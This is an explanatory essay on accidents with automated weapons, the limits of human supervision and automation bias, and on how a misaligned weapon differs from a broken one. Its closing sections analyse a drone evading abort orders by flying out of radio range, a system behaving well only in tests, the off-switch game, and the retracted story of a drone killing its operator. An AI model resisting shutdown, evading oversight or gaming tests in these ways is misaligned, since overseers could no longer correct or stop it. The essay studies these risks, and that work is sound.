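In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack in the Persian Gulf, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of reflective strips that confuse radar. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. By the usual account, four rounds hit the Missouri from two or three miles away and injured nobody. The gun could not account for a friendly ship behind the chaff.

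The second accident happened during an exercise in the Pacific in June 1996. An American A-6 Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri, whose Phalanx gun hit the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators reportedly blamed the gunnery officer for ordering the gun to fire while the aircraft was still within its engagement zone. If so, the error was as much the operator's as the machine's, because the gun attacked something that met its criteria.

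### A drone boat on a tow rope

The most recent case, which involved no ammunition, occurred on June 23, 2025, when the US Navy was testing autonomous boats in a California harbour. One of them capsized the boat towing it and threw the captain into the water. The captain declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the incident and included a Navy statement that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine.

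Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) quotes a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The crews were meant to tow the drones out to sea with their autonomy switched off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one drone a message that unlocked its autonomous mode. The software had a rule to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, but the drone was tied to a towboat. It sped off, slowed down, sped up again and swung from side to side across the towboat's bow until the towboat capsized. The drone then turned and came back fast towards the overturned boat, for reasons that remain unclear.

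The rule to keep clear of other boats, which is sensible at sea, probably explains the first part of this behaviour. The drone could not keep clear on the end of a short rope, and trying to do so may have made it pull harder.

The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the drone. A second captain steered his boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat pulled the man out about three minutes after the drone first moved. Stopping the drone may have taken longer, and Manson does not say what finally stopped it.

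Manson describes the cause as a "fat-finger mistake". Reuters reported in August 2025, citing one person with direct knowledge, that software failures also contributed, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and the outside company's autonomy software. The same person gave this explanation for a second accident in July, in which one drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. After the first accident, the program added a physical button on the boats to block accidental commands.

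### The cases side by side

| Case | Human role | What failed | Harm | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Dhahran, 1991 | Crew on duty | Timing error in the software | 28 dead; no interceptor fired | Built up over a long period of running | The Scud hit |
| Phalanx, USS Jarrett, 1991 | Automatic mode | Gun locked on to chaff | Four rounds hit a friendly ship | One burst | Burst finished |
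| Phalanx, Yūgiri, 1996 | Officer ordered fire | Order came too early; gun hit the towing aircraft | Aircraft lost, crew survived | One engagement | Aircraft destroyed |
| Patriot, Tornado, 2003 | Crew fired, under a largely automatic protocol | Broad criteria, silent transponder, poor communications | 2 dead | About 1 minute to decide | Missile hit |
| Patriot, F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic mode, with launchers on standby | False track; order to get ready caused a launch | 1 dead | Under 10 seconds from the pilot's sighting to impact | Missiles hit |
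| Oerlikon gun, 2007 | Manual mode, crew of four | Broken drive connection; end-stops possibly missing | 9 dead, 15 injured | 2 seconds at most | Burst finished; cause not stated |
| Drone boat, 2025 | Supposed to be switched off | Mistaken command; distance rule active under tow | Boat capsized, captain rescued | At least 3 minutes | Not stated |

Nobody is known to have halted the weapon during any of these failures. The Patriot launches and the gun bursts ended too quickly for anyone to intervene, and the towboat's captain had no controls. People acted only afterwards, when they withdrew the Patriots' authority to fire or took the Oerlikon guns out of service. These measures could only limit the number of later failures.

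The harm was also local. Each failure of a gun or missile battery was a single burst or engagement against something nearby or already on its radar. Most ended because the engagement was over. None of the better-supported accounts describes a weapon emptying its magazine, so none matches Scharre's extreme case of a roaming weapon that does so at wrong targets. Only the first-day report from Lohatla describes a weapon emptying its magazine, and the minister contradicted it.

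Most of the harm stayed small because these weapons had little opportunity to find a second wrong target, not because humans were supervising them. The Oerlikon gun stood in a fixed position and its crew had to start each burst, and the Phalanx protects only one ship. A drone that searches a region for hours would have more opportunities, even if its operators were just as attentive.

These seven cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and they are not a random sample. In all of them, the victims were the military's own people, contractors or allies, whose deaths usually lead to an inquiry. An army has less reason to investigate a mistaken attack on foreign civilians, and may never learn of it if the weapon was out of contact. The details of the Zaporizhzhia strike became known because Ukrainians recovered the wreckage.

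Secrecy keeps other failures, and details of the known ones, out of the public record. The Defense Science Board's full Patriot report is classified, and its public summary says there is often too little data to establish exact causes. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary of the F/A-18 shootdown, and that summary did not explain how the batteries mistook a jet for a much faster missile. The Oerlikon's manufacturer apparently hid an earlier failure from another customer. Accidents that kill no one are presumably even easier to keep secret.

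The technology has changed too. The Patriot, Phalanx and Oerlikon systems compared measurements with criteria engineers had written down, so investigators could identify the rule the Tornado had met and say it was too broad. When a neural network misidentifies a vehicle, there may be no single rule to find. Newer image recognition might avoid some of the old mistakes, since a camera could distinguish a Tornado from a missile in good light, but it could also make new kinds of errors.

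Deployments of more autonomous weapons have also been small. Replicator, the Pentagon program behind the drone boats, was meant to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025 but delivered hundreds. According to Manson, Replicator's creators were not comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel at the time of the accident. The lack of any recorded case of a runaway armed drone boat is therefore little evidence of how one would behave.

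### Human error and USS Vincennes

People also make mistakes with weapons. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. That is more than the number killed in all seven cases in the table combined.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The airliner was climbing, and the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the climb correctly, but the crew took it for an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. The captain authorised the shot about seven minutes after takeoff. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed the crew's misreading to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", a tendency to fit new information to a story one already believes.

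The Vincennes crew misread correct data from their computer. This was roughly the reverse of the F/A-18 shootdown in Iraq, where people believed a system's report of a missile that did not exist. A human in the loop can therefore introduce an error as well as catch one. The Vincennes crew also had seven minutes, which is a long time in air defence, but the extra time alone did not prevent them from shooting down the airliner.

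Human error also persisted after Patriot became more automated. Two days after the Tornado shootdown, an American F-16 pilot thought a radar had targeted him and fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, and the missile damaged it but hurt nobody.

*Machine Failing* argues that dividing accidents into human and machine error can hide their cause. The US military usually buys software in fixed stages, and soldiers often try it only near the end, when the design is expensive to change. The study traces the Vincennes and 2003 Patriot shootdowns to this process, along with the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed 10 sailors. The Navy first blamed the McCain's crew, but later investigations also found problems with the ship's navigation software. Hawley told the researchers that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that "an insect could land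 on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent so much money.

This argument weakens the case for treating the Vincennes shootdown as purely human error. But the captain, not a machine, decided to fire, and bad displays would not explain why some people read the same data correctly. Both the design and the crew seem to have contributed.

### Fewer mistakes or smaller ones?

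The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could eventually make fewer unlawful or mistaken attacks than soldiers. A machine has no fear or anger, and it can quickly combine information from many sensors. It does not have to protect its own life, so it could hold its fire when in doubt. Arkin also suggests that machines could avoid scenario fulfilment, and cites the Vincennes as an example of the harm it can cause. He presents this as a reason to study such weapons before banning them, and does not claim that existing weapons outperform soldiers.

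An automated weapon may still be set up to protect itself, as the Patriot was in the Tornado case. Its software has no life to protect, but the battery has a crew and an expensive radar, so the Army gave it rules for self-defence and trained people to fire early. An army could program a cheap drone to hold its fire and accept the risk of losing it, but would be less willing to do so with anything valuable or with people nearby.

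Scharre accepts that autonomous systems may do better than people under normal conditions, but he worries that they are brittle, meaning that they can "fail badly" outside the conditions they were built for because they cannot step back from their instructions and use common sense. A failure can also go on for longer when there is no person to refuse the next attack. Both can be true of a system that makes fewer errors than people do, as an example with invented numbers shows.

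Suppose an army flies the same eight-missile drone on 1,000 missions, and each wrong attack causes three casualties. If an operator must approve each attack, one mission in 50 goes wrong and the operator stops after the first mistake, so there are 20 wrong attacks and 60 casualties. Without approval, only one mission in 500 goes wrong, but the drone fires all eight missiles at wrong targets each time, causing 16 wrong attacks and 48 casualties. The autonomous version supports Arkin's position in that it fails a tenth as often and causes 20% fewer casualties overall. However, a single failure causes 24 casualties instead of three, which supports Scharre.

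The autonomous drone does less total harm only if its failures are rarer by a greater factor than they are larger. Here they are ten times rarer and eight times larger, so it does less harm than the other version. With 12 missiles and the same software, it would cause 72 casualties and do more harm.

Short trials would tend to make the autonomous drone look better than it is. Over 100 missions, the operator-approved drone has an 87% chance of making at least one mistake, compared with 18% for the autonomous drone. An army that ran such a trial would probably conclude that the autonomous drone was flawless before it learned about the 24 casualties.

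A commander may care more about preventing a rapid series of mistakes than about minimising total casualties. Twenty small mistakes spread over a campaign are a tragedy for the people involved, but each gives the army a chance to correct something. Eight wrong attacks in a quarter of an hour could destroy a friendly unit or start a wider fight before anyone can correct the fault. But a commander who accepts more deaths overall to avoid one large failure has to justify the additional deaths.

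Requiring human approval for each attack limits how many wrong attacks follow from one error, but not how much harm each attack does. The Vincennes fired two missiles at one target with its captain's approval and killed 290 people. A single HARM or Harpy can attack only once, so there is no second attack for approval to prevent. If software chose that one target more reliably than people do, Scharre's point about longer failures would not be a reason to avoid using it.

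## How quickly do people notice a failure and respond correctly?

Stopping a failing weapon takes six steps. A sign of the failure must appear where someone can see it, and a person must notice it, understand it, decide what to do and send an order. The order must then take effect. The weapon can keep attacking throughout, so the intervention time is the total time all six steps take.

### Where six minutes might go

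In the earlier example, a drone with eight missiles attacked every two minutes, and its supervisor took six minutes to halt it. The following breakdown of those six minutes is invented.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| A sign appears on the supervisor's screen | 20 seconds |
| The supervisor notices it | 40 seconds |
| The supervisor understands that the drone is attacking the wrong targets | 3 minutes 30 seconds |
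| The supervisor decides to halt the drone | 1 minute |
| The supervisor sends the order | 10 seconds |
| The drone receives the order and stops | 20 seconds |

A perfect radio link would save at most 50 seconds, and the drone would still make its third attack, four minutes after the first. If a better display let the supervisor understand the failure in one minute instead of three and a half, the drone would stop before the third attack, sparing three people.

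Real failures are less orderly than this sequence of steps, since a sign can appear long before the first wrong action and a mistaken fix can send people back to the third step. Accident records rarely show how long the last two steps take, which depends largely on the radio link. Better evidence exists on how long people take to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response.

### Drivers taking back control

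The most precise timings come from driving simulators, because researchers know exactly when the car asked the driver to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 miles per hour and sometimes asked them to take control. The drivers took a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds, and a real car at 70 miles per hour would travel about 800 metres in that time.

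The drivers were probably slower because they had no emergency to deal with. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that people took over sooner when the situation was urgent and later when holding a device such as a phone. Drivers may still drive badly after they take over. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off.

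Weapon crews would probably be slower than these drivers. The car in the first experiment signaled that it needed the driver, which largely handled the first two steps, and the drivers already knew what a road should look like. A weapon that has misidentified a target gives no such warning, because its software treats the target as valid. By his father's account, the F/A-18 pilot in Iraq had less than 10 seconds between seeing the missiles and being hit. A launch crew that reacted as fast as the typical driver who had been reading would have had about four seconds left to work out that the target was an American jet.

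Hawley, the Patriot specialist, expects the same trouble in self-driving cars. He argues that experience with older automated systems does not support the idea that people can drop what they are doing and smoothly take control in an unusual situation.

### Noticing is faster than understanding

On March 28, 1979, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania knew within seconds that something was wrong. Scharre, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, writes that moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but no water could get through because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it was closed. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed.

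Within thirteen seconds of the start of the accident, several automatic safety systems had come on and the operators had started another source of emergency cooling water, but none of this fixed either valve. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes. They did not discover the stuck one for two hours and 20 minutes, while the reactor lost cooling water through it. The plant suffered a partial meltdown. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion.

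The indicator lights probably explain much of the difference between the two times. The light for the closed valve was working but hidden by a tag, so an operator only had to look under it. The light for the stuck valve gave the operators no reason to suspect that valve. The control room also had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators could not tell which indicators were faulty. Some of their corrective actions were wrong, but Scharre thinks it would be unfair to call this human error, since they acted on the best information they had.

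Even people aboard a machine can take many minutes to work out what has failed. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the astronauts heard a bang, felt a jolt and had trouble controlling the spacecraft's orientation. They and the engineers on the ground still needed 17 minutes to trace the instrument readings to their source. A drone operator hundreds of kilometres away would have only the instrument readings to work from.

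On June 1, 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 recognised in 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, but crashed anyway. The airspeed sensors had frozen over the Atlantic, and the autopilot had switched itself off and returned control to the pilots. The aircraft was still flying normally, so there was no emergency. The pilots then made a series of errors that put it into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disengaged, killing all 228 people aboard.

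The pilots understood the sensor failure but not what the aircraft was doing. Scharre partly blames poor displays and automation that was hard to follow even when the pilots were flying by hand. The French investigators described an especially misleading stall warning, which stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected the data. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

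A drone's supervisor might correctly diagnose a loss of satellite navigation within seconds but not realise that the drone is now searching the wrong valley. A quick diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor has control.

### When the first fix makes things worse

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in its own software. According to a 2013 order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still had an old program that Knight had not used for years, and a new type of order reactivated it. The program could no longer detect when it had completed an order, so it kept sending more.

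Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. But the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Once trading began, the faulty program turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

Knight's engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This left all eight running the old program, so the firm sent even more unwanted orders. The fault cost about $10 million a minute on average.

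The engineers looked for the cause while the losses mounted. They could have disconnected all eight servers without knowing what was wrong with any of them. A supervisor can often stop an attacking weapon without knowing the fault, because a drone that stops firing is usually harmless and investigators can find the fault after it lands. The understanding step would then require only a judgment that something looks wrong.

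The operators at Three Mile Island and the Air France pilots could not make things safe by shutting everything down. At the plant, the control rods had already stopped the nuclear reaction, but the core was still hot and needed water. The pilots had to keep flying. A missile defence crew under attack has a similar problem, because an enemy missile may get through if the crew switches off the battery. Their supervisor may have about a minute to work out whether the real danger is an enemy missile or a malfunction in the battery. Stopping first and diagnosing later is therefore a good rule for a drone that hunts radars, but a dangerous one for a battery defending a city.

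### Watching a machine that is usually right

People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice its usual distance. They began to miss more of the jumps after half an hour, a decline psychologists call the loss of vigilance.

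According to Hawley, after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 the general in charge of the US Army's air defence school asked how crews could be alert at the right time when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley interprets the panic as the crew scrambling to work out what was happening before they could decide whether to step in.

In 1992 Hawley warned the Army about this in an unpublished paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence, but nobody acted on it. After the shootdowns the Army asked his laboratory to assess what had gone wrong, and he then led its efforts to improve the vigilance of Patriot crews, according to CNAS (2017). A specialist on the official investigation told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

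Hawley judged that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to oversee it. Automation had changed the crews' job from controlling engagements to monitoring them, which gave them less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. They also got less practice, so they were slower to spot unusual situations and respond to them. Training consisted largely of "rote drills", and the Army moved soldiers to other jobs before they became really proficient. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official classification.

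The Army later changed the training. Instructors now teach crews that the system can be wrong and how to check its identifications. The Army also added a layer of oversight to the chain of command. But the training did not get much longer, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script. His evidence comes from investigations, tests and long experience rather than controlled experiments, so he is more persuasive about why crews fail than about how often they do.

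Some organisations do stay alert around dangerous machinery. Hawley mentions air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, which researchers call "high-reliability organisations". Their staff expect things to go wrong and look for small errors before they grow. Several of these organisations had to build a separate culture to stay this alert, often in conflict with their parent organisation, and an army does not build one by giving soldiers a supervisory screen and a short course.

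### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Unlike a loss of vigilance, it can affect a fully alert person. An operator may study the screen carefully, disagree with the software and still accept its answer.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They ran two experiments with more than 500 people in total, each playing a drone operator. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then one of the pictures again without its mark. They had to say whether it was an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers had told them the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random.

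Participants reversed their decision in most cases where the robot disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, which is no better than chance. However, they were not soldiers, and no real lives were at stake. The robot's advice was also random, so deferring to it lowered accuracy more than deferring to a good system would, since a good system would often be correcting a real mistake. The experiment shows how easily people defer, but a military would need to know how accurate its own software is to estimate how much harm deference does.

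*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with help from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent they said the AI was. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a brief introduction to AI could make them rely on it more before further experience made them better judges of it. This is only a guess, because the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

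Deferring to a machine can also be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon's software misidentifies one target in 200, while a supervisor checking the same targets misidentifies one in 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, then in 10,000 engagements the supervisor would catch 49 of the software's 50 errors but would also object to 199 correct identifications. When the two disagreed, the software would be right about four times in five.

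A supervisor who learned this from experience would have a good reason to stop objecting, and nearly all the software's errors would then go uncorrected. Whether the objections are worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For a drone that hunts radars, 199 unnecessary refusals mean some enemy radars survive another day, which an army might gladly accept to avoid 49 attacks on friendly ones. But for a missile battery, each unnecessary refusal could let a missile through.

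Little is known about how reliance on AI is affecting military staff. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring the effects of AI tools on their users or taking steps to keep them sharp. A former senior military official who had worked on AI in combat told the publication that the urgency of deploying the tools might be the reason. The problem predates chatbots. *Machine Failing* quotes a Navy review of the 2017 USS John McCain collision, which found that designers tended to add automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

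### The Chinese ship

The clearest recent example of misplaced trust involved a chatbot that could not fire weapons. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026) reports that the chatbot's mistake nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial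 ones.

The analyst did not catch the mistake and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the report was formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. The second use of AI may therefore have done as much damage as the first, because readers might have questioned a chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen but had no obvious reason to question the finished report.

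The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered how the analyst had produced it. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits the discovery to more experienced analysts who checked the underlying information. Commanders called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

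Human checking caught the error before anyone boarded the ship. People went back to the evidence behind the report and saw that it did not support the conclusion. They did not need a better chatbot or a special detection tool to do this. They also had time to question the report, because boarding the ship required making plans, launching aircraft and assembling a team. Even if nobody had questioned it, the boarding team would presumably have looked at the cargo before anyone treated it as a weapons shipment, but by then the Chinese government might have been responding to an armed boarding.

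Human checking also caught the error very late. The analyst missed it, as did anyone who approved the report's release and the commanders who first acted on it. Each person who received the report could have questioned it, but they may all have assumed that somebody earlier had checked the manifest. In a faster operation, such as an air strike on a truck about to drive away, a check this late would probably have come after the attack.

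The story rests entirely on unnamed people. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the most careful breakdown: four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were airborne. Ynetnews attributes all three claims to four sources. On a smaller point, Israel National News has one person calling the report "entirely false" and saying it "almost started a war", while The Indian Express attributes the two remarks to different people.

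All these articles draw on CNN, so they don't corroborate one another. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. Four people described the same near miss, so the basic sequence of events is fairly credible. The claim that it almost started a war can't be checked, because it depends on what China would have done. The Maritime Executive expected a serious diplomatic incident, which seems a safer prediction.

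The chatbot probably made the error more dangerous by making it quick to produce and easy to present well, though a tired analyst could also have misread a manifest without one. Intelligence officials told CNN that AI was putting analysts under pressure to write and share reports faster, and one source said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth announced a strategy to give AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, there is no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. Even if each user rarely makes such an error, three million users could make many, and the people experienced enough to catch them would have more reports to check.

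### When supervision is real

Supervision can limit damage only if a person completes all six steps before the weapon runs out of ammunition. This is far easier with a drone that attacks once an hour than with one that fires every few seconds.

A supervisor also has to be looking at the right machine. Suppose one soldier oversees 200 drones, the number in the Chinese television report, and spends 10 seconds checking each one. Checking them all would take more than 33 minutes. A drone that fired a missile every two minutes could fire all eight of its missiles between checks. Alarms could direct the soldier to the drones that need attention, but only for faults the designers had anticipated, and 200 drones could produce many false alarms. With four drones, the soldier could check each one every 40 seconds and might learn how it normally behaves.

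Supervisors can catch few errors by watching a display that shows only the system's conclusion. In the Tornado case, the screen showed an anti-radiation missile because the software had classified the aircraft as one, and the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture that might have contradicted it. A useful display would include a camera image or data from a separate sensor, so that the supervisor has evidence to check the conclusion against. In the Chinese ship case, the manifest provided that evidence once someone went back to it. Army instructors now teach Patriot crews to question the system's identifications, but crews can do this properly only if they have a source of information other than the same software.

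The supervisor needs the authority to stop the weapon, even when the evidence is incomplete. Formal permission may not be enough, because a junior soldier who wrongly halts an attack may let an enemy escape, and may expect more blame for that than for going along with software that the whole army trusts. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not aborted the missiles. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. A commander who wants people to use the stop button would have to protect those who use it and turn out to be wrong.

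Hawley would add skill to these conditions. He argues that crews have to learn from hard cases when to trust the system and when to look more closely, which takes far longer than learning the controls. Even with a slow drone, a clear display and sole responsibility, a person who had never seen the drone fail would supervise it poorly.

Some weapons cannmeet these conditions. Hawley accepts that a battery facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles needs a high level of automation, and warns that people who supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed or hold it back when it has to fire. An army may have good reasons to use such a weapon, but when estimating how much damage a fault could do, it should assume that nobody will intervene before the engagement ends, even with a trained crew at the screen.

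## How would a misaligned system differ from a broken one?

A broken weapon makes mistakes that serve no purpose. If the radar-hunting drone has a faulty receiver, it may attack a friendly radar, then an empty hillside, and then fly past a hostile radar. A misaligned drone competently pursues the wrong goal, so its mistakes all serve that goal. The drone in the earlier example, which earned a reward for every radar that stopped transmitting, recognises a friendly radar as friendly, plans a good approach and destroys it anyway, because the radar counts towards its score.

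The two drones could look the same after a single wrong attack. Investigators who recovered the software might find a record that the broken drone had labelled the radar hostile, while the misaligned one had labelled it friendly. They could also rerun the attack in a simulator with the radar moved behind a hill. A fault that depended on one viewing angle would probably disappear, but the misaligned drone would fly round the hill to raise its score by attacking the radar.

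Testing is much better at finding malfunctions than misalignment. A random fault that appears in one flight in 100 has a 63% chance of showing up at least once in 100 test flights. A misaligned system that could distinguish a test from a mission might score best by sparing friendly radars in every test, in which case even 10,000 test flights would not reveal the misalignment.

Misalignment could delay the first of the six steps in stopping a weapon, because the weapon shows no sign of failure. It could also block the last step, because obeying a halt order lowers the weapon's score. A malfunction can do the same by accident, for instance if a targeting fault also disables the radio. Unlike a malfunctioning weapon, though, a misaligned one could get better at evading people as it becomes more capable.

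### The incentive to prevent an abort

Suppose the drone scores 1 for a completed mission and 0 for an aborted one, and operators abort with probability 0.3. If the drone lets them abort, its expected score is 0.7. Now suppose it can prevent an abort in a way that lowers its score by c, perhaps by burning extra fuel to fly behind a ridge where the radio signal doesn't reach. It then always completes the mission and scores 1 − c, which is more than 0.7 whenever c is below 0.3. If c is 0.1, for example, the drone scores 0.9.

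The threshold is the probability of an abort. The drone has almost nothing to gain by avoiding aborts if operators abort one mission in 50, but a great deal if they abort half. An army that responded to bad behaviour by aborting more often would therefore strengthen the drone's incentive to avoid aborts, unless it also made them harder to prevent.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) mentions a common objection, that a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself. The paper also quotes Stuart Russell, one of its authors, on a robot sent on an errand: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Nobody programmed the drone in the example to preserve itself, and it gets no points for surviving, but it can't complete the mission if somebody stops it.

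The argument depends on the drone being fairly sophisticated. The drone must in some way take account of the chance of an abort, have an action available that would prevent one, and choose its actions by their expected score.

An obvious remedy is to give the drone the same score for an aborted mission as for a completed one. It then gains nothing by preventing an abort, but it may cause one, since alarming the operator could be easier than finding a radar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss earlier work by Soares and colleagues that ran into this problem. At best, the approach Soares and colleagues took made a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

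### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose building machines that are uncertain about what their operators want. In their game, a machine can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human what it plans to do and let the human decide. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows whether the planned action is good or bad.

Suppose the drone has found a radar that it estimates is hostile with probability 0.7 and friendly with probability 0.3. Destroying a hostile radar is worth 1 and destroying a friendly one is worth −2. The operator knows whether the radar is hostile.

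| Drone's choice | If hostile (70%) | If friendly (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without asking | 1 | −2 | 0.1 |
| Ask the operator | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accepting oversight is still worth 0.7, but acting alone is now worth only 0.1. The operator now aborts only the attacks that would have been worth −2, so each abort prevents a mistake, whereas in the first example each one deprived the drone of a success. The paper proves that if the human always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

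This works only because an abort gives the machine information. If aborts came at random, asking could never beat the better of the other two choices. In war, an enemy who had broken into the radio link might send some of the abort orders, which would make aborts closer to random and weaken the drone's reason to obey them.

Human error also weakens a system's reason to defer to its supervisor. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. A trained supervisor is a much better judge than a toddler, but may still be worse than the software. In the earlier example, the software misidentified one target in 200 and the supervisor one in 50. With the payoffs in the table, attacking without asking would be worth 0.985 on average and asking first would be worth about 0.975, so the drone would do slightly better by ignoring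 its supervisor.

The designers could reverse this result by penalizing wrong attacks more heavily. If destroying a friendly radar were worth −5 instead of −2, asking would still be worth about 0.975, but attacking without asking would drop to 0.97. So whether a drone like this defers depends partly on the penalty its designers set for a mistake, as well as on how good its supervisor is.

A machine can also be too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine is less useful when it is less sure than its evidence warrants, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to people with limited powers of reasoning, and concludes that a machine will then leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. The paper does not claim that this uncertainty is enough.

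Jamming removes the option of asking. The drone in the table would then choose between attacking, worth 0.1, and switching off, worth 0, so it would attack a radar that had a 30% chance of being friendly. If attacking a friendly radar had a payoff of −3 instead, the drone would switch off.

A more basic limitation is that the machine in the game is trying to do what the human wants. The drone that scores a point for every silenced radar does not have that goal, and it has no uncertainty for an operator to resolve. The game is therefore a proposal for how to build a machine, and gives no reason to expect that a machine trained on a fixed score will defer. Even a machine built this way might disable its switch if it could learn what people want from another source, as the paper notes.

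### The drone that "killed its operator"

The best-known story of a weapon resisting its operators describes an event that never happened. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied by US Air Force* quotes him as saying "we were training it in simulation". He said the operator sometimes refused permission to attack, and the drone then killed the operator.

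The story spread widely. On June 2 the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had held the conference, added a correction to its website, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and there had been no simulation. Gizmodo also quotes him as saying that the Air Force had never run such an experiment and would not need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible.

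The story is therefore no evidence of how a real drone behaves. It illustrates the same incentive as the example above, but leaves out how that incentive depends on the approval rules. If a person has to approve each attack, killing the operator doesn't help the drone, because a dead operator can't approve anything. It helps only if the drone is allowed to attack unless somebody stops it, or if the drone can forge an approval. The incentive to remove a supervisor is therefore stronger with a human on the loop than with a human in the loop.

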